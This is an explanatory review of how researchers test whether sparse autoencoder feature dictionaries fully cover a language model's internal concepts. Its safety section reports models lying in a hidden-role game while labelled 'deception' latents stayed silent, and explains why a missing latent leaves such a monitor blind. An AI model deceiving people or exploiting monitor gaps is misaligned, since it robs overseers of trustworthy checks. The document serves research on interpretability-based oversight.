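# Validating the coverage of learned feature dictionaries in neural networks

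## What is a learned feature dictionary, and what would full coverage mean?

A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions that researchers use to break up a neural network's internal activity so they can interpret it. A language model computes with long vectors of numbers that people can't make sense of directly. With a dictionary, researchers can rewrite each vector as a short list of active entries, many of which people can name, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "an error in computer code". The usual tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activity of the larger one. Identifying what a dictionary has left out is much harder than describing what it contains, because researchers have no entry to inspect for a missing feature.

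### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied small public models, including Pythia-70M, whose main activation has 512 numbers.

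Each of the 512 numbers tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, where a concept is any property of the input that a person can state and label, like "the text is French". Under the linear representation hypothesis, the model stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite a famous result about word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen". How far the hypothesis holds is unsettled. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate a weak version (some concepts are directions) from a strong one (all are), and report that the strong version is false for some models.

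A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably handles far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model uses directions that are only nearly at right angles, and the number of these grows exponentially with the dimension. This causes interference, because a concept that is present also registers faintly along its neighbours' directions. The network can tolerate interference if most concepts are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five made-up features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear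 what carries over to real networks.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the mechanism in an even smaller example. Let two independent features each equal 1 with small probability p and 0 otherwise, and store only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, the first feature is on; if h is −1, the second is. This reading fails only when both are on and cancel, which happens with probability p², or once in ten thousand examples at p = 0.01. But the reading is nonlinear, because it treats positive and negative values of h separately. The best linear formula recovers only half the variance of each feature, however small p gets. A linear tool can therefore suggest that half of a feature is missing when the feature can be read almost perfectly.

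### The decomposition, and how an SAE learns it

A dictionary writes every activation x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b + e(x)

Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. The vector dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and fᵢ(x) is a nonnegative number that measures how active the latent is on this input. The vector b is an offset that is the same for every input. The reconstruction error, e(x), is the part of x that the other terms don't account for. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) keeps this error as a separate component in its analyses. The equation holds for any dictionary, however poor, because e(x) makes up any difference, so what matters is how large e(x) is and what it contains.

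Training starts with a recording. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and save the activations. For each latent, the SAE's encoder computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU: fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ). The decoder then multiplies each direction by its latent's activity and adds the results to b, which gives an approximation x̂. Training adjusts the weights, the biases and the directions to make a loss small. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the loss for one activation is

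‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the squared length of e(x). The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each latent's activity and is scaled by λ, so the SAE ends up using few latents on any one input. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct x in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. If the penalty left out the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower it by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to match, which would leave the output unchanged.

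Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs this way, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The average number of latents active on one input, called L0, was under 300 in all three. Later designs control sparsity differently. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activities on each input, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.

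The recipe itself gives reasons to expect gaps. The reconstruction loss weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, and Shi and colleagues note that this can differ from how much the direction matters to the model's behaviour. A rare or faint concept adds little to the loss, so learning a latent for it reduces the loss only slightly. Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to resolve it. The encoder's design also affects which concepts a dictionary captures. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that ReLU and JumpReLU encoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, while TopK in effect assumes that every concept occupies the same number of dimensions. Real concepts may not fit these assumptions. Days of the week, for example, lie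 on a circle in a two-dimensional plane. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and real activations, SAEs systematically missed concepts that broke the assumptions of their design, so changing the design can reveal some concepts and hide others.

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of one of the model's sublayers from that sublayer's input. Its latents therefore describe a step of computation rather than a state. A crosscoder can read and reconstruct activations from many layers at once, which suits concepts represented across several layers. Most of the evidence on coverage concerns SAEs and may not transfer to transcoders or crosscoders.

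### Why there is no answer key

Cunningham and colleagues define full coverage in its strictest sense. If each activation is a sparse sum of unknown vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, the network's true features, then a dictionary is complete when every gⱼ has a latent pointing in approximately the same direction. This can be checked in a toy network, where the experimenter chose the features, but not in a language model, where nobody knows the gⱼ or how many there are. The number of latents doesn't show how many features were found, because the researcher picks it in advance and many latents may be unused. In the largest of the Claude dictionaries, about 65% never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues do not believe they found anywhere near "all the features" even in their one layer. They think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short, and say they have no estimate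 of the total.

It isn't clear what a complete dictionary would contain, because "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first, "any function of the input", would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any property humans understand", would exclude anything a model might discover before people do, such as a chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. They tentatively settle on the third, "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", and concede that it is slightly circular.

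A list of features that people draw up can also use the wrong concepts. Templeton and colleagues recall a debate over Othello-GPT, a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features meaning "black has a piece here" or "white has a piece here", but the network turned out to represent "the player to move has a piece here" and "the other player has a piece here". Scoring a dictionary of that network against the black-and-white list would have penalized it for omitting features the network did not represent in that form.

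### Four things "coverage" can mean

In the absence of a key, researchers test what they can measure, and the meaning of coverage changes with the test. Four meanings come up:

- Activity reconstructed: e(x) is small across a large sample of text.
- Known concepts given a latent: for each concept on a prepared list, some latent is active when the concept is present and inactive when it is not.
- Task information preserved: a classifier can answer questions about the input from the latents about as well as from the original activation, whether or not any single latent matches the question.
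- Causes of behaviour captured: when researchers switch latents off or turn them up, the model's output changes in the way their reading of those latents predicts.

Shi and colleagues offer a finer scale, with six levels of claim about a feature. They stress that one level does not necessarily imply the next, which is also true of the scale used here.

A dictionary can meet one definition of full coverage and fail another. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) observes that an SAE of unlimited width with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still explain nothing. For example, take 1,000 recorded activations, 100 of them from French text, and give each activation its own latent that copies it. The reconstruction error e(x) is zero on these recordings, but the dictionary has no latent for "the text is French". Instead, it has a hundred latents that each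 recognise one French example. A classifier with access to all 1,000 latents could sort the recorded examples correctly by memorising which hundred are French, but it could not classify a new sentence. A researcher could also swap the reconstructions into the model without changing its output, but the latents would not explain why the model continues in French.

The most active latents are not always the ones that most affect a model's output, as an example from Templeton and colleagues shows, though they call it somewhat cherry-picked. When Claude 3 Sonnet named the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball (Sacramento), only three of the ten most active latents were also among the ten whose removal affected the answer most. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects but ranked 70th by activity.

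### Probes and scores

Several of these tests rely on a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's internal activations. For example, researchers might collect activations from French and non-French snippets, label them, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. A dense probe uses the full activation, while a sparse probe can use only a small number, k, of the dictionary's latents. A sparse probe therefore succeeds only if a few latents capture the concept.

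A probe gives only limited evidence, whether it succeeds or fails. A linear probe would fail to recover the two features stored in one number, although a slightly more expressive probe recovers them almost perfectly. Conversely, Shi and colleagues point out that many properties can be read linearly even from randomly initialised networks, so a probe can find information that the trained model never uses.

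Researchers score a probe or a single latent by comparing its outputs with the labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 snippets are French, and a latent fires on 80 snippets, 60 of them French.

| Score | Definition | For this latent |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the snippets on which it fires, the share that have the concept | 60 of 80, or 0.75 |
| Recall | Of the snippets that have the concept, the share on which it fires | 60 of 100, or 0.60 |
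| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low | 0.67 |
| AUC (area under the curve) | The chance that a random snippet with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | 0.79, if it always fires at the same strength |

Each private latent in the silly dictionary has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01 for French, so reporting only precision would make the dictionary look excellent.

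### Why gaps matter for safety

Templeton and colleagues found latents connected with deception, secrecy and treacherous turns. They hope interpretability might one day give high assurance that Claude will not help with weapons of mass destruction, based on which latents are active and which stay inactive. They caution that their work does not show that any latent is useful for safety. Still, it is natural to argue that if no deception latent is active, the model is not deceiving anyone.

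How safely we can infer that an answer is honest because a deception latent didn't fire depends on the latent's recall. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of answers are deceptive and that the dictionary has a latent that fires on 90% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones. If the latent doesn't fire, the chance of deception drops from 10% to about 1.2%. If the dictionary has no such latent, the chance stays at 10%, but someone watching the monitor can't distinguish this case from the first because nothing fires in either.

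There is some reason to worry about the second case. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them. The Claude dictionaries were also trained on text without the chat format. Even a latent with the right name may be the wrong one. For example, a latent that fires on stories about liars may have nothing to do with the model's own lying.

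In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 38 models into a hidden-role game in which lying helps to win, and every model lied at least once. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive during the lies. The evidence is thin because the work is preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels may be wrong. Wrong labels would matter for coverage because the dictionary might still contain a usable latent under another name, which better labelling would find. If the latent is missing, someone has to train a different dictionary.

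## How much of a model's activity does a dictionary leave unexplained?

The most direct way to look for gaps in a dictionary is to measure its reconstruction error, e(x), because this requires no labels or list of concepts. Researchers either compare the reconstructions with the original activations, or replace the activations with the reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

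### Two scores for reconstruction

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the dictionary's squared error by the squared error of a trivial guess, the average activation x̄:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here E means the average over a sample of tokens. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than guessing the average activation every time. Many papers instead report 1 − FVU, called "variance explained".

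FVU measures only the size of an error, not its effect on the model's output. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that errors in attention activations, which come from the sublayers that move information between tokens, may have a larger effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore also look at cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs, uses the rise in this loss as its primary measure of fidelity and FVU as its secondary one.

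A raw rise in loss is hard to interpret, so some researchers convert it to a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

Loss recovered is (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model), where L_model is the model's ordinary loss, L_SAE is its loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace them. Zeroing the model's main activation wrecks its predictions, which makes the denominator so large that almost any reconstruction scores well. Suppose the ordinary loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 12.0, and the loss with reconstructions is 2.2. Loss recovered is 98%, but a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 can erase the gains from a great deal of training.

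In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Loss can also improve while the dictionary's latents stay the same. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, froze an SAE and fine-tuned the model around it, which cut the gap in loss by 30% to 55%.

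### Error that a linear formula can predict

Larger dictionaries and more compute may not be enough to bring FVU to zero. Gao and colleagues found that a scaling law fit their results much better when it included a floor on the error. In the conference version of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), the fit for GPT-4 is L = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084), where L is the normalized squared error (the same ratio as FVU) and C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. Under this fit, L stays above 0.09 however large C gets. They hadn't expected this, and suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise or structure that SAEs can't easily learn.

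In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error itself, which they call dark matter. They ran 300 passages through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activations at layer 20, each a list of 3,584 numbers. Passing these activations through the Gemma Scope SAEs gave about 247,000 pairs of an activation x and its error e(x). They fitted linear formulas on 150,000 pairs and scored them on the other 97,000 by R², the share of the target's variance that a formula predicts.

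Engels and colleagues tested how well a linear formula can predict e(x), the error an SAE makes when reconstructing an activation x. For the size of the error, they fitted a weighted sum, ‖e(x)‖² ≈ a·x plus a constant, which had an R² between 86% and 95%, depending on the SAE. For the whole error vector, they fitted a matrix, e(x) ≈ Bx plus a constant, which had an R² between 30% and 72%. They concluded that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length). A revised version (2025) added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the ranges widened to 70–95% for the norm and 15–72% for the vector. The norm was much harder to predict in the first few and last few layers, so their conclusion describes the middle layers better.

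Adding the prediction Bx to the SAE's reconstruction still leaves something over, and Engels and colleagues call its share of the variance the nonlinear FVU. They compared layer-20 SAEs with an L0 of about 60 and between roughly 16,000 and one million latents. The nonlinear FVU stayed nearly flat at 0.122. The total FVU fell along the curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of latents. Subtracting one fit from the other splits the unexplained variance as follows.

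| Part of the variance | W = 16,384 | W = 1,048,576 | Unlimited W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features: shrinks as the dictionary grows | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Linear error: predictable from x, but remains at any width | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Nonlinear error, including encoder error | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Total FVU | 0.311 | 0.219 | 0.186 |

Encoder error arises when the dictionary has suitable latents but the encoder picks the wrong ones or gives them the wrong strengths. To estimate it, Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary's directions and replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that chooses latents for each activation separately. With the same number of active latents, total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. Encoder error therefore accounts for only a small part of the nonlinear error, most of which would remain with a better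 encoder.

On the fitted curve, each doubling of the dictionary removes about a fifth of the unexplained variance attributed to absent features. Growing the dictionary 64-fold, from 16,384 latents to about a million, reduces FVU by 0.09. Another 64-fold increase, to 67 million latents, would reduce it by only about 0.024. If the trend holds, even an unlimited dictionary would leave 18.6% of this layer's variance unexplained, which is about 85% of what the million-latent SAE leaves unexplained.

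That is a large extrapolation from one layer and one family of SAEs, and a curve with a lower floor and a slower decline might fit the same points about as well. The floor also depends on L0. Allowing more active latents per token lowers the nonlinear FVU but gives people more of them to interpret. Large SAEs make their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so the gaps aren't scattered at random over the text. This finding doesn't depend on extrapolation.

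### Does predictable error mean missing features?

Engels and colleagues argue for something close to the view that the predictable half of the error consists of concepts the SAE hasn't yet learned. They assume that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part that no short list of directions can describe, and that the SAE has learned the most common features, each slightly wrong. The error then contains the unlearned features, the dense part, and distortions introduced by the SAE. If the unlearned features point nearly at right angles to the learned ones, a matrix can extract them from the activation x. The argument assumes that no matrix can predict the distortions, because they come from a nonlinear encoder.

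A small example shows why the norm is predictable too. Take two features at right angles, with strengths 2 and 3 when present. If both are on, x = (2, 3) and its squared norm is 13. If only one is on, the squared norm is 4 or 9. The weights a = (2, 3) give a·x = 13, 4 and 9, so a linear formula predicts the squared norm exactly. The match gets worse when a feature's strength varies or the directions overlap.

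But error can be predictable even when no feature is missing. If an SAE had every feature but made every reconstruction 10% too short, its error would be e(x) = 0.1x, which a linear formula predicts perfectly. This matters because Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short. Engels and colleagues checked whether B was only undoing this shrinkage. If it were, the predicted error would point the same way as x, with a cosine similarity near 1 (perpendicular directions score 0). The similarity was about 0.5, which rules out uniform shrinkage as the only explanation, but an SAE that shrank some directions much more than others could also produce a similar value.

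Dense features may also account for some of the unexplained activity. In his thesis, Engels hypothesises that the subspaces SAEs miss contain features that are inherently dense, meaning they are active on so many inputs that a sparse dictionary has trouble representing them. Some missing features would also show up partly as nonlinear error, because a linear formula recovers only half the variance of two features stored as their difference.

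Engels and colleagues tested their method on data where they knew the answer. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, hid some of its latents to create missing features, and added noise to imitate the dense part and the distortions. The estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the distortions. A second test, on sums of random vectors, failed. Even with no noise added, the share of variance that the method explained fell and then rose as more features were hidden, when it should have followed a straight line. They argue that random vectors imitate language model activations poorly, and other work supports this. Still, the successful test used directions an SAE had already found, while the method is meant to reveal what SAEs miss.

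They also trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error. If the predictable part consisted largely of unlearned features, a new SAE should do clearly better on it than on the rest. It did only slightly better. The FVU was 0.54 on the predictable part and 0.59 on the rest, and automatic explanations of the latents scored about five percentage points higher on the predictable part.

The unpredictable part, like the rest, damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise. The revised paper moves the argument about unlearned features and distortions to an appendix and presents it as a hypothesis, which seems appropriate. The predictability is well established for middle layers, but it is still uncertain how much of it comes from missing features.

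### Dictionaries for a single subject

One reason for gaps may be that a general dictionary has to spread its latents over every subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, about 195,000 clinical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance across all values of L0 and recovered more of the loss. Their latents included "infectious mononucleosis" and "hair cells in the auditory system". The Gemma Scope latents the paper lists for comparison include the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

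A linear formula also predicted less of the medical SAEs' error. This fits the idea that a general SAE's predictable error includes specialised concepts it had no room for, and it is probably the best evidence for that idea here. The result for the nonlinear part of the error is harder to interpret, because O'Neill and colleagues describe that part as smaller but report a higher nonlinear FVU. Nonlinear FVU is a share of the total variance, so the nonlinear part must have grown while the total error shrank.

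Some of the improvement may come from the layout of the text rather than its medical content. The training set consists mostly of exam questions in one uniform layout, and an SAE that has learned this layout has an advantage on similar text. No one has a list of the features a domain requires, so the measurements don't establish O'Neill and colleagues' conclusion that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all of them. The results do show that FVU depends on both the dictionary and the text, so a dictionary's FVU on web pages is weak evidence of how well it reconstructs clinical notes.

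### Concepts that are curves

Another possible source of error is structure that no single direction can describe. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. The model seems to use this geometry. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly.

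An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. It can use a small fixed group of latents that all help reconstruct every point, in proportions that change along the curve. Or it can tile the curve, so that each latent fires on only one stretch of it. For example, one latent might fire for early ages and another for late ones.

A growing dictionary can lower its FVU by adding more tiles to a concept it already had, without covering anything new. Suppose the concept is a circle and only one latent may be active at a time. Four evenly spaced directions leave 18% of the circle's variance unexplained, and twelve leave about 2%. If two latents may be active at once, the four directions reproduce every point exactly. An SAE can therefore represent a curved feature without error, but doing so uses up some of the limited number of active latents, which must also represent everything else in the text.

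In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs mix the two solutions. Several redundant latents fire on each point, some selective and some not, which they call dilution. In synthetic data with known manifolds, SAEs captured the curves best when about four latents were active. Low reconstruction error didn't guarantee that the latents for one curve formed a coherent group. To find such groups, they looked for latents that fire together unusually often or unusually rarely, because latents that tile the same curve tend not to fire together. Someone who inspected those latents one at a time could easily conclude that the dictionary didn't represent age, even though several latents represented it together.

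It is unknown how much of the 18.6% floor comes from curved structure. A circle lies in a flat plane, so if an SAE missed it entirely, a linear formula could still predict the resulting error, which would then count as linear. Curves seem more likely to explain fragmented latents than the nonlinear remainder.

### Which concepts are lost

Even an exact measure of explained variance wouldn't identify the concepts a dictionary is missing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so each had room for every feature. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features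 and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

These features were random directions, which Engels and colleagues found to be a poor substitute for real activations, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each latent's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. The directions could still change considerably within that limit, so the latents weren't fully random. But the result suggests that an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding the directions the model uses.

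Rare concepts barely affect the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Suppose a concept appears in one token in 10,000, and failing to represent it there adds an error equal to 5% of the average variance. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises FVU by 0.05 × 0.0001, or 0.000005. If the concept were the model's own deception, two dictionaries that differed only in whether they had a latent for it could both have an FVU of 0.22 after rounding.

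## How many known concepts have a feature of their own?

Someone has to look for a rare concept by name to notice that a dictionary lacks it. In a catalogue test, researchers list concepts that the model demonstrably knows and search the dictionary for a latent that matches each one. This reveals specific gaps, but the results depend heavily on which concepts the researchers list and what they count as a match.

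### London boroughs and chemical elements

Templeton and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents.

For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on, and a human rater judged whether the explanation singled out the concept, or some part of it, as most important. For example, "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass, while "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail.

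The 60% could be too low or too high. This search would miss a borough's latent if it ranked sixth, or if it fired only on an earlier token. A latent could also pass because of its explanation but not fire on most mentions of the borough. Even without a latent for a concept, a dictionary may still represent it through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City.

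They also examined which concepts get a latent by taking 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counting how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, and elements that rarely appeared did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that ever fire). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so that frequency was slightly under one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents for an even chance.

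The counts are rough, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. More importantly, the SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's own, so the experiment can't show whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' text or in the model's text matters. Researchers could fill a known gap by adding examples of the concept to the SAE's text if frequency there matters, but this might not help if the frequency in the model's text is what matters.

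### Chess and Othello

Board games allow a stricter test because a program can label every position exactly. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) studied two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random but legal Othello games. The models received only lists of moves, but linear probes can recover the board state from their activations almost perfectly. A dictionary that fails to capture the board state is therefore missing information that the activations contain.

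The main catalogue has one property for each type of piece on each square. Chess has 12 types of piece, counting the two colours separately, and 64 squares, which makes 768 properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Othello has two types of disc and the same number of squares, which makes 128. Karvonen and colleagues also made a list of strategic properties for chess, including pins, forks and available checks.

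Their coverage score treats each latent as a yes-or-no detector. The latent counts as "on" when its activity exceeds some fraction t of the highest value it ever reaches, and they tried values of t from 0 to 0.9. For each property g in the catalogue G, they kept the best F1 of any latent i at any threshold t, and then averaged over the catalogue:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_{i,t} F1(latent i at threshold t, property g)

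If a catalogue has three properties and their best F1 values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, coverage is the average, 0.57. Three matches of 0.57 would give the same score, so the average alone doesn't show whether any property is missing altogether.

Their second score, board reconstruction, lets several latents jointly cover one property. On 1,000 games, they found every latent that detects each property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its latents was on, and computed the F1 of the whole predicted board. A latent with low recall does little harm to this score if other latents detect the cases it misses.

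For comparison, they trained SAEs on a copy of each model with random weights, and they trained linear probes on the real activations. The best scores were:

| Score | SAE on a random model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

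Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents detect combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent has high precision for each piece, but it misses every position that has only one of them, so its F1 for either piece is low. Enough of these latents together can still recover most of the board. The exact chess figures are somewhat uncertain, because an appendix to the paper lists lower best scores for the same properties, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

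Karvonen and colleagues excluded pieces on their starting squares from the reconstruction score. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, scored 0.01. When they included those pieces, the score rose to 0.52, because early in a game one can guess most of the board just from the number of moves played.

### How the best of thousands can flatter a dictionary

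Coverage uses the best match among thousands of latents, and some latents will match a concept by luck. Suppose a concept is present in 5 of 1,000 snippets, and every latent in a useless dictionary fires on 5 snippets at random. A latent that fires on two of the concept's 5 snippets has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.4. Each latent has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing this well. The chance that at least one does is 2% with 100 latents and 86% with 10,000.

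The strategic chess properties show how misleading a raw score can be.

| Property | Linear probe, trained model | Best latent, trained model | Best latent, random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player to move could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

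An F1 of 0.54 for "could give check" is weak evidence that the dictionary covers the concept, because the best latent for a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about chess, scores 0.52. That baseline score may reflect how common the concept is as well as luck. A latent that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the concept's frequency p, which gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). If the player could give check in 35% of positions, such a latent would score 0.52. The high score for having a queen isn't impressive either, because whether a player has one is easy to guess from the length of the game.

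Forks have the lowest score on the trained model, 0.38, but they are better evidence of a real match than queens because the random model scores only 0.07 on them. The probe also scores only 0.68 on forks, so some of the shortfall may be due to the model, which may not represent forks linearly, or at all.

A fixed pass mark doesn't solve the problem. *Tree SAE* (2026), which uses a catalogue of first letters, counts a latent as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. By that standard, the random chess model would have a latent for "could give check".

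### Concepts that are only partly covered

Many concepts fall between having a clean latent and having none. One reason is feature splitting, where a concept with one latent in a small dictionary has several narrower ones in a large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest one, so splitting doesn't account for all of the new latents.

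In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting in Gemma Scope's SAEs, using the first letters of words as a simple catalogue. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with capital L and lowercase l. If each latent fired on a different half of the L words and on nothing else, each would have an F1 of 0.67, but their combined F1 would be 1. Chanin and colleagues detected splits by training sparse probes with one more latent at a time and checking whether F1 rose by more than 0.03. They don't consider splitting a serious problem in itself, since the pieces are still easy to identify.

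Feature absorption is more troublesome. It happens when a general latent doesn't fire on some cases it should cover, and a more specific latent fires instead. Another of the SAEs had a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most S words, but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a linear probe recognises its first letter. The SAE had a separate latent for "short", and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". This latent fired about five times as strongly as the main one usually does, which made up for the small component. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model's preference for the letter S dropped far more than when they switched off any other latent. Switching it off had little effect once they had removed its S component.

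The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and "short" never occurs without "starts with S". A person would want both latents to fire on the word "short", each with strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. But the SAE can instead point the "short" latent along the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, and keep the S latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Nothing changes on other S words. The dictionary whose S latent misses "short" therefore has the lower loss, so training favours it.

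Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four exactly when the features occurred independently. But when the researchers made one feature occur only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the more specific feature was present.

"A is for Absorption" measures absorption in real SAEs by finding words whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly even though none of the SAE's main latents for that letter activate. Such a case counts as absorption if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and points at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. Every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider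 and sparser SAEs.

They think their figures are probably too low, because the measure doesn't count cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents absorb the feature together. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a fractional measure that counts partial absorption and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

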